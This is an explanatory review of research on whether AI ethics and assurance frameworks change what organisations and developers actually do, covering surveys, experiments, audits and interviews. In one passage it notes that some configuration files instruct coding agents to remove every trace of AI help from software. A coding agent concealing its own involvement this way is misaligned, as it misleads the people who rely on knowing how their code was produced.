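# AI ethics frameworks and AI assurance frameworks: the evidence on whether they change what organisations do

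## What ethics and assurance frameworks are, and what counts as a change in behaviour

An AI ethics framework is a published set of principles, such as fairness, transparency or accountability, that AI systems should meet. It usually includes no set procedure for checking whether a system meets them. An AI assurance framework is a procedure in which someone gathers evidence about an AI system or an organisation, judges it against criteria, and reports the result to a person or body that relies on it. Governments, international organisations, technology companies and universities have produced many of both. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) describes a systematic review that found 84 published sets of principles. Whether any of these frameworks change how organisations build, buy, release or withdraw AI is a separate and harder question.

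### Stating a principle and checking it

The UK government's 2023 white paper on AI regulation contains a typical set of five principles. Under its fairness principle, AI systems should not undermine people's legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes. Few people would object to this, but a team building a system to screen benefit claims could not learn from it how large a gap in error rates between two groups is unfair, or who should measure it.

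Singapore's *AI Verify testing framework* is an assurance framework in the form of a checklist. Each item has an outcome to aim for, the steps that should produce it, and the documents or measurements that would confirm the steps took place. The company marks whether it has completed each step and adds an explanation where needed. The AI Verify Foundation offers the checklist to developers, internal compliance teams and external auditors.

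Ethics and assurance frameworks overlap because many assurance frameworks use ethics principles as their criteria. AI Verify's checklist covers 11 principles. The Australian Government's *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) goes through the country's eight AI Ethics Principles one at a time, and New South Wales attaches a mandatory risk assessment to similar principles. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) says that principles set out "what" a system should achieve and assurance techniques help people work out "how". The useful comparison is therefore between stating a principle and checking whether it is met.

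The word "assurance" comes from accountancy, and the UK guide divides the work into measuring, evaluating and communicating. Several exercises fit that description. An impact assessment is an attempt to anticipate a system's wider effects, such as those on equality or privacy. A bias audit checks a system's input data and decisions for unfair differences between groups. A conformity assessment tests a product against set requirements before it reaches the market. All of them need standards agreed in advance, without which, according to the guide, they provide advice rather than assurance.

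It also matters who does the assessing. In a self-assessment, the team or organisation that builds or uses the system judges it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's records, technology and claims by a qualified party, who can then assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards. That party may be employed by the organisation. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes internal audits, which a company's own audit team carries out, from external ones. An internal audit team may work quite separately from the engineers, but the organisation is still judging itself, so an internal audit is a form of self-assessment. A third-party audit is carried out by an outside body, whoever pays for it.

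Neither internal nor external checking is clearly better in every respect. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company knows its own system well but has a commercial interest in the result, while outsiders often lack that interest but have limited access. The market for outside checking is also young. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies selling AI assurance in Britain, but says the quality of what they sell is unclear. It cites a World Privacy Forum estimate that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could themselves lead to harm.

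### Four levels of evidence

People who ask whether a framework "works" can mean very different things by it. Four levels of evidence keep the meanings apart.

| Level | What has happened | What usually shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Uptake | An organisation has adopted a framework or says it follows one | A policy page, a signature, a survey answer |
| Activity | Staff have done work because of the framework | A completed assessment, test or report |
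| Decision change | A design, purchase, release or withdrawal went differently from how it would have gone without the framework | Records of the plan before and after the assessment |
| Outcome change | The system performs measurably differently, or harms fewer or different people | Error rates, complaints or harms in actual use |

Suppose a benefits department buys a model that scores claims for fraud risk and sends the highest-scoring claims to investigators, who can freeze payments while they investigate. The minister announces that the department follows a set of ethics principles, including fairness. The announcement counts as uptake, even though nobody has yet examined the model.

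Suppose the department's data team then assesses the model on past claims and finds that it flags 6 in every 100 honest claimants with irregular earnings, compared with 2 in every 100 honest claimants on steady wages. The team sets this out in a forty-page report and recommends fixing it before launch. This is good activity, but the department keeps the report on file and launches on the date set in the contract, without the fix. Anyone counting completed assessments would record this as a success, even though the assessment did not change what the department did.

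Or suppose that the head of the department reads the report, delays the launch by three months and has the supplier remove the variable that records how often a claimant's earnings change. That is a decision change, provided the supplier was not going to remove the variable anyway. But the model can recover much of the same information from a claimant's occupation and the number of corrections to the claim. A year later it still flags 5 in every 100 honest claimants with irregular earnings, so the assessment has barely changed the outcome.

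A system can also improve without any change in the organisation's paperwork. An engineer may drop a variable after reading a code of ethics without ever filling in a form, and the improvement will then be visible only in the system itself.

Real organisations show similar gaps. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and found that policies, practices and outcomes diverged. They also cite a survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues in which 80% of auditors reported making recommendations that nobody implemented. That 80% would include an auditor with a single ignored recommendation, so it doesn't show how often recommendations are ignored, but it does suggest a common problem is that activity does not lead to a decision.

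Researchers studying corporate responsibility outside AI faced the same problem. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) calls on them to move from studying whether companies carry out their programmes to studying how those programmes affect the environment and society.

### Why causal evidence is scarce

Uptake and activity are easy to study because they leave documents. To study changes in decisions or outcomes, researchers need to know what would have happened without the framework, which is hard to establish for several reasons.

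Careful organisations tend to adopt frameworks first, so adopters may have fewer accidents than other companies even if the framework had no effect. Costs could make this selection bias worse. Brundage and colleagues worry that if auditing stays optional, responsible developers will bear the expense and the weakest developers will stay out. A comparison of audited and unaudited companies would then largely reflect differences between those that volunteer and those that don't.

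Surveys have a different weakness because they rely on self-report. The people who answer questionnaires about responsible AI often work on it themselves, so they may have an interest in reporting that it has an effect. Even an honest respondent may not know whether an ethics review or a bug delayed a launch.

Secrecy also makes it hard to study whether frameworks change behaviour. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals to get their 25 interviews. Many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four who did talk refused to be recorded. Researchers can avoid this problem by using public material, as Frimpong (2026) did in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, which compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using governance documents, public statements and reports of disputes. Such sources can establish that a company had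 an oversight body and that a dispute occurred, but not how a release meeting would have gone without that body. Frimpong chose the case-study design to explore processes rather than to isolate causes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outside assessments of whether developers of the most capable models keep to their own safety frameworks also remain limited, and there are no standardised external audits.

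Even when an outside check appears to have worked, no one can observe what would have happened without it. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in the UK and the US found safety problems in unreleased models, which the developers then fixed before release. This is about as strong as evidence from single cases gets, because outsiders found the problems and the fixes followed. It still doesn't show whether the developers' own staff would have found the same problems soon afterwards.

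A good comparison would need two groups of similar systems, one assessed and one not, assigned in a way that doesn't depend on teams' enthusiasm for assessment. A government could draw lots among projects, or introduce a requirement in some agencies a year before others. Researchers would record each project's planned design and launch date before the assessment began, so that they could see what changed. People with no stake in the result would measure errors and complaints in both groups, in the same way and for long enough to catch harms that appear late. They would also have to count the projects that teams abandoned, or never proposed because they expected them to fail the assessment, since a framework that works mainly by deterrence produces very few dramatic reversals.

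### Symbolic adoption

An organisation may adopt a framework, or any other policy or procedure, for show while its daily practice stays the same. Sociologists call this symbolic adoption and have a well-developed theory of why it happens. Critics call it ethics-washing or audit-washing when it misleads outsiders.

The idea goes back to Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). Organisations everywhere were building more elaborate formal structures, yet researchers kept finding that these structures only loosely controlled the work. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt offices, programmes and procedures because the surrounding society regards them as proper. A personnel department or a research unit brings legitimacy, which helps the organisation gain resources and survive, whether or not the unit makes anything more efficient.

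General rules fit particular jobs badly. An organisation that enforced them strictly would work worse, and one that inspected itself closely would mostly create a public record of its own inconsistencies. So it "decouples", keeping the formal structure in place while the work follows practical needs and everybody assumes that everybody else is acting in good faith. Goals become vague ("Hospitals treat, not cure, patients"), data on results disappear, and inspection becomes a ceremony. Adding an assessment to empty principles may therefore not make them effective, because the assessment can become ceremonial too.

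Meyer and Rowan also thought decoupling was most likely where results are hard to check. Customers and governments can inspect a car and prove that it is defective, but nobody can so easily discredit a high school graduate. Similarly, it is easy to test whether a fraud model crashes or how often it agrees with investigators, but harder to test whether it treats claimants fairly.

Policy and practice can separate without bad faith, and the different causes look the same to someone reading the company's website. Meyer and Rowan thought that the confidence people show in a decoupled organisation is "in no way fraudulent" and may be the best way to get decent work out of them. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinationals. It found that companies under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways,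 sometimes on purpose and sometimes because local managers responded without coordination. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) argues similarly that in AI ethics the gap can open from below, when staff have unclear roles, few resources and the wrong incentives. Frimpong proposes a separate term, "ethics suppression", for oversight that exists on paper but loses its authority as competition increases.

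Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, added a second kind of decoupling, in which an organisation does what its policy requires but the work does not achieve the goal. They consider this kind more common and more consequential. The benefits department that removed a variable and hardly changed its error rate is an example. Ali and colleagues think this kind of decoupling is likely in AI ethics because the results are so hard to measure.

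### The main views

Many critics hold that principles are toothless. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026) lists the usual reasons, which are that the principles are abstract and conflict with one another, suitable metrics are lacking, and accountability inside companies is weak. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) finds repeated warnings in the literature that a company can publish a statement instead of accepting real accountability, which fits with Thilo Hagendorff's critique of ethics guidelines. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* says there is little evidence that these documents have meaningfully changed the design of AI systems, but it relies on a paper from 2019, when most of them were new. The lack of evidence is also partly to be expected when nobody can see the decisions.

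Others think the critics are looking at too short a period, because principles gradually change what people regard as normal and then what legislators write into law. Verma and colleagues credit the European Commission's expert group, which published ethics guidelines in 2019, with laying the groundwork for the EU AI Act of 2024, a binding law that requires risk management, documentation and record-keeping. If they are right, a study of what developers did in the year after the guidelines appeared would miss the main effect. The claim is difficult to test, though, because the EU might have passed much the same law without the guidelines.

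The argument for assurance is that someone can check a company's claims. Brundage and colleagues argue that an outside auditor judges safety without the pressure to launch, and that a company expecting a review may fix problems earlier. Both effects depend on the auditor seeing enough of the system to contradict the company.

Sceptics argue that assurance turns into paperwork, and even Brundage and colleagues, who want much more auditing, list the "checkbox exercise" among the dangers. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) explains this in economic terms. A vendor can reduce a risk, or it can produce visible signs of having reduced it, such as documentation. When the signs cost less than the remedy and enforcement depends on evidence that others can verify, even vendors that are not unusually cynical produce the signs instead of reducing the risk.

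The last view is that decisions change only because of enforcement, such as the prospect of a fine, a lost contract or a refused approval, and that the framework's wording is secondary. Frimpong's argument about competition gives this view some support, since an ethics team that can only advise is easy to overrule when a rival is about to ship. But the effect depends heavily on what the authority enforces. A fine for failing to complete an assessment would make the benefits department produce its forty-page document. To reduce the error rate, someone would probably need the power to delay the launch or to penalise the department for the errors themselves.

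## Whether reading an ethics code changes a developer's decisions

An ethics framework would work most directly if developers read it and then made different decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this with the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest computing society. The code covers software in general rather than AI in particular, and the ACM describes it as a basis for ethical decision-making. The experiment found no effect. Critics of AI ethics often cite the paper, sometimes for broader claims than its findings support.

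### The ACM experiment

The participants were 63 undergraduates on a software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States, each with at least five years' experience. They all read that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. The rest read only that it was based on strong ethical standards. Everyone then read 11 vignettes, each a short description of a dilemma at work, and chose one of two actions or "unsure" for each.

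One vignette resembled a real dispute between Waymo and Uber, which began when a Waymo engineer took self-driving car code home. Participants could either download data to a personal hard drive and keep working at home, or stay late at the office. Among the professionals, 84% chose to stay late, whether they had seen the ethics code (41 of 49) or not (47 of 56).

The researchers compared the groups with a Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the answers to a vignette together and checks whether one group's ranks are higher than chance would explain. Eleven independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive about 43% of the time, so they also applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for multiple tests. No vignette showed a statistically significant difference for students or for professionals. Leaving out two students who had barely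 looked at the code did not change this result.

But the study could easily have missed a useful effect. If the control group split evenly on a vignette, then by a standard power calculation the code would have had to shift the professionals' answers by about 27 percentage points, and the students' by about 35, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The correction raises both figures. A code that changed the mind of one developer in ten would be well worth having, but this experiment would probably not have detected it.

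The largest gap was on a vignette about intellectual property, where 71% of the professionals who had seen the code chose the first action, compared with 50% of those who had not. Even this difference was not statistically significant. It may well be due to chance, since the students showed almost no gap on the same vignette (45% against 47%), but the study was too small to tell.

The result is harder to interpret because the control group was also reminded about ethics. If any such reminder makes people answer more carefully, both groups would have done so, and comparing them would not reveal the effect. The experiment therefore tests whether a detailed code adds anything to a general reminder.

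The experiment also measured what people said they would do after seeing the code once. McNamara and colleagues chose this method after pilot interviews with software engineering researchers suggested that people might not recall their own ethical decisions at work or might be uncomfortable discussing them. No participant had a real manager, deadline or job to lose, and those pressures could make a code easier to ignore. But a real employer can train people on a code for years, and an employee can point to it when refusing an order. We can't tell from the experiment which of these matters more.

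The researchers did find one difference, which was unrelated to the code. Another vignette resembled the "Dieselgate" scandal, in which Volkswagen cars ran software that cut their emissions only during inspections. When the researchers asked afterwards about news stories, 19 students mentioned the scandal. None of them had chosen to build the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44 students (p = .013). Of the 105 professionals, only one mentioned the scandal and 42 chose to build the software.

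McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers might make better decisions if they saw how their own choices resemble notorious cases. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence for it comes from 19 students who already knew the story, not from students assigned to learn it. Students who follow such news may care more about ethics to begin with, or they may have recognised which answer was respectable.

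### Experiments with AI developers

In *Biased Programmers?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues looked at what engineers built instead of what they said. About 400 machine-learning engineers each wrote an algorithm to predict people's mathematical ability from details on a job application, then ran it on 20,000 people whose test results the researchers knew. About four-fifths of the engineers were on a university bootcamp and did the task as graded homework, and the others were freelancers.

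The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. The first received training data from an unrepresentative sample, a realistic flaw that can distort a model's predictions. The second received data without the flaw. The third received the flawed data and a plain reminder that algorithms can be biased. The fourth received the same data and reminder, plus a short, jargon-free paper on correcting for the flaw.

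The reminder made the predictions more accurate, but mainly by reducing variance (how erratic the errors were). It did little to reduce bias, the systematic error it was about. Engineers who understood the technical paper did reduce bias, but most engineers didn't follow its advice, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. Data quality mattered most, and about a third of the benefit of better data arose because engineers who had it worked harder and responded more to incentives.

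This is better evidence than the ACM experiment because the researchers measured an outcome and had far more participants. But the study tested a reminder rather than a full code, and no engineer had to choose between a fairer model and a profitable one.

Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) returned to the idea of learning from stories in a more recent experiment, reported in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (RAI stands for "responsible AI"). They began by observing meetings at a technology organisation whose governance team had written templates and training for its data scientists. One data scientist skipped the sections on fairness and validation when she filled in a design template. Another team completed its assessment templates after the work was done, only to show clients that it had complied.

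The researchers then used a language model to write "sticky stories", vivid accounts of unexpected harm from the kind of system the reader works on. In one, a maintenance model learns that few people use a building's accessible lift and delays its repairs until the lift breaks down with a disabled employee inside. In a controlled study of 29 practitioners, most with no particular commitment to responsible AI, those who read sticky stories spent ten times more time identifying harms than those who read ordinary stories, and found five times as many new categories of harm.

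These results only partly fit the Dieselgate finding. Nahar and colleagues think that many practitioners have grown numb to headlines about biased hiring tools and predictive policing, which they see as bad but irrelevant to their own work. If so, a famous scandal may influence developers less than an obscure failure in a system like their own. The experiment measured activity, but a longer list of possible harms is useful only if it leads someone to change the system, and the study did not follow participants far enough to see whether it did.

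Coding agents, AI systems that write and edit software, now read ethics codes too. Developers give these agents much of their programming and leave standing instructions for them in configuration files. *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao, 2026) examined 40,079 such files on the code-sharing site GitHub and found ethics-related statements in 39.4% of them. Most of the statements concerned the people involved in developing the software rather than its users or the wider public. Whether agents follow these statements remains untested, but this should be much easier to test than whether people do, because a researcher can run the same task many times with and without the instruction.

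### Corporate codes outside AI

Companies in other industries have used codes of conduct for decades, and researchers have studied them much more than AI ethics codes. Kaptein and Schwartz (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Business Codes*, found 79 empirical studies. Of these, 35% concluded that codes were effective, 16% found a weak positive relationship, 33% found no significant one and 14% had mixed results. One study found that codes could do harm.

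Kaptein and Schwartz attribute much of this disagreement to differences in definitions and methods. Studies that ask people whether codes work tend to get favourable answers. In one survey, 91% of managers said they were satisfied with their own company's code, but their satisfaction is weak evidence of how anyone behaves. Studies of students tend to be more negative, perhaps because many test decisions immediately after the students have read a code. Kaptein and Schwartz call this "a rather simplistic approach" to how codes influence attitudes, and the ACM experiment later used much the same design.

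Comparisons between companies have a different problem. A company that fears legal action has an extra reason to write a code, so companies with codes could break the law as often as others even if the codes helped. Following one company over time avoids this, but the review found only three studies that did so. In one of them, damage to company vehicles at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport fell by 25% in the six months after the airport introduced a code. The study measured an outcome, which is rare in this literature, but it covered only one employer, and something else may have changed in those months. Kaptein was also an author of that study, and had helped more than 40 companies develop codes.

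In an older experiment covered by the review, Ford and colleagues (1982) asked people to imagine that their boss had made a large error in a report and wanted them to sign it and destroy the correct figures. Some participants were told that the company's code granted amnesty to anyone who told the boss's superior the truth. Their decisions differed by only 3% from those of participants whose code did not cover the situation. Ford and colleagues concluded that codes don't really work. Kaptein and Schwartz reply that the experiment showed only that the manager had more influence than the code. Even if they are right, a code would do little to change the decisions of a developer whose manager wants to ship a product.

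Later research has tried to separate the effect of having a code from the effect of enforcing it. *Good apples in good barrels* notes that meta-analyses, which pool results from multiple studies, suggest that strong enforcement reduces unethical behaviour, though the number of studies is limited. It also argues that conscientious people respond more to enforcement. If so, penalties may have less effect on the people whom principles also fail to influence.

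The evidence on codes without enforcement is less consistent. *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime* (Schell-Busey, 2009) pooled earlier studies and found that codes, enforcement and support from top management each had a positive effect on ethical decisions and behaviour. *Toward Effective Codes* (Kaptein, 2011) found that the existence of a code explained very little of the unethical behaviour observed. Adding the code's content, how the company communicated it and whether managers backed it raised the share explained to 32%. Kaptein also found that codes can backfire. The two studies differ on whether a code alone has a small effect or almost none, but both suggest that it matters what managers do with it.

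### Hagendorff, Munn and the defence of guidelines

In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) compared 21 major guidelines and asked whether they affect decisions in AI development. His short answer was "No, most often not," and he borrows the sociologist Ulrich Beck's comparison of ethics to "a bicycle brake on an intercontinental airplane". A company that breaks its own principles risks bad publicity, and a professional body may restrict an individual's membership, but he considers both threats weak. The company also benefits from publishing the principles, because legislators may take them as a sign that the industry can govern itself.

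Hagendorff cites the ACM experiment as showing that the effectiveness of codes is "almost zero" and that they do not change professionals' behaviour. The study was too small to establish the first claim and did not observe behaviour. His main argument, which concerns incentives, doesn't depend on the experiment and is better supported by the corporate research on enforcement. He acknowledges exceptions, such as Google's withdrawal from the military AI project Maven after employees protested, but notes that the company may have been protecting its reputation.

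Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, goes further, arguing that words such as "fairness" are so contested that a company can define them to suit a product it has already designed. He adds that principles are unlikely to be followed when the industry and the education system largely ignore ethics and nobody is penalised for breaking them. One of his examples is the external council that Google announced in 2019, which was to review the company's AI projects but had no power to veto them. He thinks principles are harmful as well as useless, because they divert money and people from better work, including auditing. He too overstates the result of the ACM experiment, writing that developers "did not alter their established ways of working", but the researchers never watched anyone work.

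Defenders of guidelines accept that abstract principles give too little guidance and can't enforce themselves, but reply that some vagueness is unavoidable. If a trait is more common in one group than in another and a model can't predict it perfectly, certain reasonable measures of fairness conflict mathematically, so no guideline could prescribe one measure for every use. A good guideline can require developers to choose a measure, explain the choice and publish it. The benefits department from the earlier example would then have to state before launch the largest gap in error rates it would accept, and an outsider could later check whether it had stayed within that limit.

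Defenders of ethics guidelines argue that a guideline doesn't need its own penalties, because legislators can build it into a standard or a law, or a company can make a binding public commitment to follow it and become liable if it doesn't. The EU's CE mark works partly this way, since manufacturers of many products certify for themselves that they meet European requirements.

This is a good answer to the claim that guidelines are useless in principle. It is a weaker defence of the guidelines companies have already published, because it is about what better guidelines could require and includes no evidence that the existing ones have changed decisions. Accepting it also means accepting much of Hagendorff's argument, since the pressure to comply would come from the law or the risk of being sued.

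## How many organisations put ethics principles into practice, and what stops the rest

The ACM experiment tested only the effect of showing ethics principles to developers. A company can also appoint staff to apply its principles, review products against them and refuse to launch a product that falls short. Surveys suggest that most organisations using AI have adopted some principles or standards, but that far fewer have taken these further steps. Interviews with the people responsible help to explain why.

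### The Australian Responsible AI Index

In Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025*, 94% of 418 decision-makers said their organisation had AI standards or guidelines. The questionnaire also listed 45 specific practices, such as reviewing training data for bias or testing models regularly. On average, organisations had implemented about a third of them.

The research company Fifth Quadrant ran the survey, and the Australian Government's National AI Centre sponsored it. The respondents came from an online business panel and worked at organisations with at least 20 employees that were using or introducing AI. They answered a 15-minute questionnaire about AI strategies that they directed or strongly influenced, and the researchers did not inspect any systems or ask for documents.

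An organisation gets two points for each practice it has implemented, one for each it plans to implement and none for the rest. Fifth Quadrant groups the practices into five areas, rescales each area to 20 points and adds them up for a score out of 100. The average score in 2025 was 43. An organisation that planned to implement every practice but had implemented none would score 50, which is in the second-highest of four bands, the one Fifth Quadrant calls "Implementing".

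Human oversight had one of the survey's widest gaps between how respondents rated their organisations and what those organisations had done. While 58% gave their organisation at least eight out of ten for making sure that people could control AI systems or intervene in them, only 23% had implemented "specific oversight and control measures" for AI that learns or acts autonomously. Fifth Quadrant's press release *Australia launches first national Responsible AI Self-Assessment Tool* (2025) reported the second figure as the share that had "fully implemented" human oversight.

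The answers don't fully support that description. The 23% figure is for a single practice, which an organisation that uses AI only to draft letters might reasonably not need. A more general practice, giving people a way to intervene in critical AI decisions, stood at 37% and is closer to the subject of the confidence question. Using that figure reduces the gap from 35 percentage points to 21, which is still large.

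Similar gaps appear elsewhere in the survey when each general claim is set beside the closest specific practice.

| What respondents claimed in general | Share | Closest specific practice | Share that had implemented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can control AI systems or intervene in them (rated 8 or more out of 10) | 58% | Ways for people to intervene in critical AI decisions | 37% |
| People can challenge the use or results of AI in good time (agreed) | 80% | A formal process for challenging AI-driven decisions | 36% |
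| Robust processes keep unfair treatment to a minimum (agreed) | 76% | A review of training data and algorithms for bias | 41% |

Some of this difference may come from the questions. People readily agree with flattering general statements, and a manager who would listen to a complaint may think the organisation has a way for people to challenge decisions, even without a formal process. But the lack of a formal process would probably still matter to a customer whom an AI system had wrongly refused.

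The most widely adopted practices tended to involve writing things down. For example, 49% of organisations kept comprehensive documentation of how they developed their AI. About two-thirds used AI from outside vendors, but only 21% had assessed a vendor's claims about performance, the lowest figure for any of the 45 practices. *Sceptical by design* (Blasco-Arcas and Lee, 2026) describes a similar pattern more widely, in which 75% of organisations have policies on AI use but fewer than half monitor their systems for accuracy or misuse.

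It is hard to tell from the index whether organisations are improving. In Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* (2024), the average score was 44 and the figure for oversight of autonomous AI was also 23%. The list of practices grew from 38 to 45 between the two surveys, so the one-point fall in the average means little. Results from before 2024 are not comparable, because Fifth Quadrant changed how it calculated the index that year. The first survey, in 2021, used different categories and had corporate partners including the insurer IAG and the telecoms company Telstra. Gradient Institute's *The Responsible AI Index report has launched* puts the share of "mature" organisations in 2021 at 8%. The 2024 survey also put 8% in its top band, "Leading", but the two surveys used different measures.

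Politicians have sometimes presented the results as more certain than they are. In *Aussie businesses need more guidance on safe AI adoption*, Ed Husic, then industry minister, announced that 78% of businesses in the 2024 survey believed they were using AI safely and responsibly, but that this was correct in only 29% of cases. The survey involved no inspections, so "correct" can only mean that respondents' beliefs matched their other answers.

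Fifth Quadrant later put the questionnaire online so that any organisation could assess itself, and nearly 250 did. Their average score was 44, which Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* takes as a sign that the national figure is about right. But more of the online group fell into the extreme bands, with 31% in the lowest and 21% in the highest, compared with 17% and 12% in the panel survey. The online group also rated itself lower, giving its ability to use AI responsibly 5.9 out of 10, while the panel gave its capability to build responsible AI 7.4. Overconfidence may therefore depend partly on who answers the questionnaire.

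Both groups had few controls for AI already in use. In the online group, 45% had a committee on AI risk or governance, but only 20% had robust processes for noticing when a live system's performance drifts or new risks emerge, and 21% had a way to put things right for members of the public harmed by a system.

### Developers' own reports and the unused toolkits

People who build AI give a more favourable account. *Ethics Practices in AI Development* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer, 2025) surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024, recruited through the research platform Prolific and online forums. About three-quarters had experience of developing AI, and 68% of those said they always or often considered ethics principles in their work. Of the 60 managers who described their company's practices, 60% said the company had ethics guidelines and 52% said it regularly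 audited its AI systems for ethical compliance.

Nearly two-thirds of the developers who answered said that their company assessed the ethical risks of its products, but it isn't clear that they all meant the same thing. When the researchers asked for details, one developer described the security team's regular compliance checks and another wrote only "Peer reviews". Such practices may be useful, but they don't necessarily involve asking whom a system might treat unfairly.

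Baldwin and colleagues also found that people who said they knew more about governance initiatives, such as the EU AI Act, said they considered ethics more often. They conclude that this knowledge drives ethical practice, but the survey can't establish that because both measures are self-ratings from the same questionnaire. People who rate themselves generously would score highly on both, and developers who already care about ethics have more reason to read about regulation.

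Developers who want practical help have many tools to choose from. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, including software, checklists and guidance. It listed more than 1,000 at one point, and 939 by the end of July 2025 after a regular review. RAi UK's *Frameworks and Toolkits for Assuring Responsible AI* (2025), from a British research programme, found little evidence that any of these tools are widely used.

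Evidence that organisations use these tools may be scarce only because few people have looked for it. The OECD does not assess how relevant or effective the tools are, and RAi UK was still asking whether potential users had not heard of them, did not need them or had no staff to run them. Upkeep is also a problem. One team funded by RAi UK produced a toolkit to help small businesses meet transparency rules, then found that it lacked the capacity to keep the toolkit up to date as the law and the technology changed.

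In a trial at the software company Kainos, managers responsible for delivering projects received a set of cards with questions about 16 aspects of responsible innovation, and researchers surveyed them weekly for eight weeks. The managers liked the cards, which prompted teams to ask whether AI was the right solution. Handling physical cards engaged people more than reading points on a board. But the cards also took up extra time, and there was some uncertainty about how clients would react. The surveys recorded the managers' experience, which is good evidence that they used the cards but doesn't show whether any client received a different product.

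### From the announcement to the launch

Few people inside a technology company are likely to object if it announces that its AI will be fair. The ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed mostly found product teams agreeable, and one said that everybody told her they were happy to help. Problems began when helping meant giving something up.

Senior leaders may sincerely believe that their company follows its AI ethics principles when it does not. In 2026 the Institute of Business Ethics and its partner Acteon interviewed leaders in ethics, AI and technology roles about how their staff used generative AI. According to Cambridge Network's *New research*, some recognised that they had no clear way to verify what employees were doing with it. Some also described organisations where adopting AI seemed to matter more than using it responsibly.

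The company's next step is often to set up an ethics team. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that such a team would not exist without some support from senior management. But the teams lacked the authority to require changes before a launch, and the money and staff for work such as relabelling a flawed dataset. A former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice-president would back the team if it interfered with a launch. The researchers also interviewed a director at a large technology company who had never consulted its fairness team and said ethical problems rarely came up there. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

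Someone must then turn "fair" into an instruction an engineer can follow. When ethics workers recommended tools for comparing a model's performance across demographic groups, engineers asked whether they had to reach a score of 80% or 85%. Often there was no clear answer, and no legal standard to follow. The same problem arises with transparency in instructions to coding agents. Some of the configuration files Gao examined require the agent to disclose that AI helped write the software, while others require it to remove every trace of that help.

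Many engineers also don't think about such questions in terms of ethics. In interviews reported in *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), many people working on AI agents reasoned from the law, company policy or normal business practice. Some regarded AI tools as neutral and thought ethical responsibility lay with the user.

Engineers seem most likely to put ethics principles into practice when the principles match what they already want. Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*, interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, about the government's eight AI ethics principles. Reliability and safety came up in 19 interviews, transparency in 18, fairness in 10, and human-centred values, which include human rights and individual autonomy, in only three.

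One CSIRO researcher described splitting genetic data between machines so that none of them held a whole genome. This protects privacy, but the researcher said the reason was speed. Protecting privacy would sometimes have made models less accurate, and one team avoided this trade-off by working only on data that raised no privacy concerns.

These counts don't show that CSIRO neglected human rights. The interviewers began by asking each person for the three or four principles most relevant to their work, and many people at a science agency build systems for fields such as agriculture or environmental monitoring. Interviewees did describe some enforcement, though. Researchers needed an ethics committee's approval to use sensitive data, and a project could end early if the data's owner refused access.

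At a technology company, the product manager usually decides whether there is time for an ethics review. The people Ali and colleagues interviewed said that teams often asked them for a review only after training the model, when a serious problem would mean a missed deadline. Reviews went better at the design stage, because a team could still change direction easily. Several interviewees thought that leaders should make early reviews compulsory.

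Performance targets also made the ethics workers' job harder. Companies judge product teams on figures such as revenue and monthly users, and some teams assumed that any change to improve fairness would make their model less accurate. An intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged was asked to assess whether it should slow some activity down to reduce harm. The product team did not have to prove that its plan was harmless, but to persuade managers, the intern's team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving the activity alone than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence strong enough to show this.

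Frequent reorganisations also broke up the personal relationships that ethics workers relied on in place of formal authority, and the same intern had three bosses in three months.

By the time a product launches, whether an ethics principle is applied may depend on one person's willingness to object. An ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that he left his company because he expected to be the one who found a serious problem just before or after a launch, and he had no protection if he reported it. Interviewees thought people from marginalised backgrounds faced greater pressure, partly because they more often felt obliged to speak up.

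*Who Governs the Builders?* (2026), a study led by Alessia Vlasceanu and supervised by Caroline Jay, describes the same difficulty among ordinary engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. According to the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), the engineers interviewed could readily identify problems such as unfair automated decisions and describe safeguards they wanted to add, but said that deadlines, box-ticking compliance and rewards for speed prevented them from adding them. Vlasceanu concludes that training individual engineers harder will make no difference.

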